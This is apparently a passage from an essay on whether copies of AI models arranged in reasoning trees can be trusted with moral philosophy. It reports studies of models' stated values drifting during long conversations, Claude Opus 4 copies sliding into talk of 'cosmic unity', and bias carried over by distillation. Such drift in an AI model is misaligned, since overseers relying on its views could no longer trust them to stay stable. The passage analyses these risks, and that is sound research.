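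Test questions usually make the morally important facts easy to find. Researchers compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than ordinary people on standard cases, but several did worse than people on new cases that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details. Armstrong's pigeon example also depends on the ability to pick out the important facts. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, add that most evaluations measure whether a model's outputs match human attitudes, while far fewer measure whether it can apply a principle to a case by finding what matters and reasoning to a verdict. An overseer's copies would need that reasoning ability more than they would need to match human attitudes.

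### When models talk for a long time

Value drift in people takes years, but researchers can observe something like it in a model within an afternoon. Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, let them hold long conversations or read at length, and asked again. After ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, more than half of GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted. A model's stated beliefs may not predict its behavior well, and a person might also revise some opinions after ten rounds of good discussion. But more than half is a lot when the whole tree depends on the model's views staying stable.

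In 2025 Anthropic let pairs of copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with no assigned task. Nearly all of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. Within 30 turns, most had moved on to mutual gratitude and cosmic unity, and some ended in near silence. Anthropic hadn't trained the model to do this. The conversations resemble zhukeepa's story of people who approve of each step on the way to eternal bliss, although the story has a whole civilization at stake.

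These results partly support Christiano's design. Drift inside a conversation ends with the conversation, and each copy of Hana starts afresh after fifteen minutes with a definite question. Two idle models that agree with each other are therefore a poor guide to how the copies would behave. But this protection ends at distillation, when developers train the next model on what the copies wrote. The next model would start with any slight bias that all the copies share, and a fresh start wouldn't remove it.

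### Grades for philosophy

In one study, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in his *New York Times* column. The raters were members of the public, so the result shows that they liked the advice. The persuasion trials suggest that this is weak evidence that the advice was right.

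Ratings by philosophers would be better evidence, but raters will tend to favor conclusions they already believe. They can still judge whether an essay is clear, states an opponent's view fairly and avoids known mistakes. The Dennett experiment avoided this bias by asking who wrote the text, a question with a definite answer, so it tested imitation rather than quality.

### Working without an answer key

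In the trials of divided reasoning, researchers used the answer key both to score the finished trees and to improve them. Ought chose its thresholds by looking at which claims were true. Reppert and colleagues improved a program by finding the component that had failed, which someone can do only after seeing a wrong result. A question about promises to the dead has no answer key, so researchers can't use one to score a tree or improve it. Being unable to improve the tree may matter more, because a tree might still work without being scored, but any faults it has will remain if nobody can repair them.

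Developers could tune a tree on checkable tasks and then give it philosophical ones, much as Shulman proposed for rules of reasoning. As with his proposal, the tree might not then weigh considerations well. Some skills would probably carry over, such as spotting a contradiction or asking for a missing premise. Ought's judges were bad at asking for missing premises even with a film review, so there is plenty to improve before trying philosophy.

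The few theories that philosophers have agreed to reject could serve as a test in between. One is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which Edmund Gettier refuted in a three-page paper in 1963. Current models were trained on text that discusses his counterexamples, but many people have never read about them. Researchers could give the old definition to a tree of such people, with fifteen minutes each, and see whether they find the flaw. If they did, it would be real evidence that divided reasoning can refute a bad philosophical theory. It would be hardly any evidence about how much a Sunday at the grave is worth, because a counterexample can show that a theory is false but not how Hana should weigh her mother against $2,900 a year.
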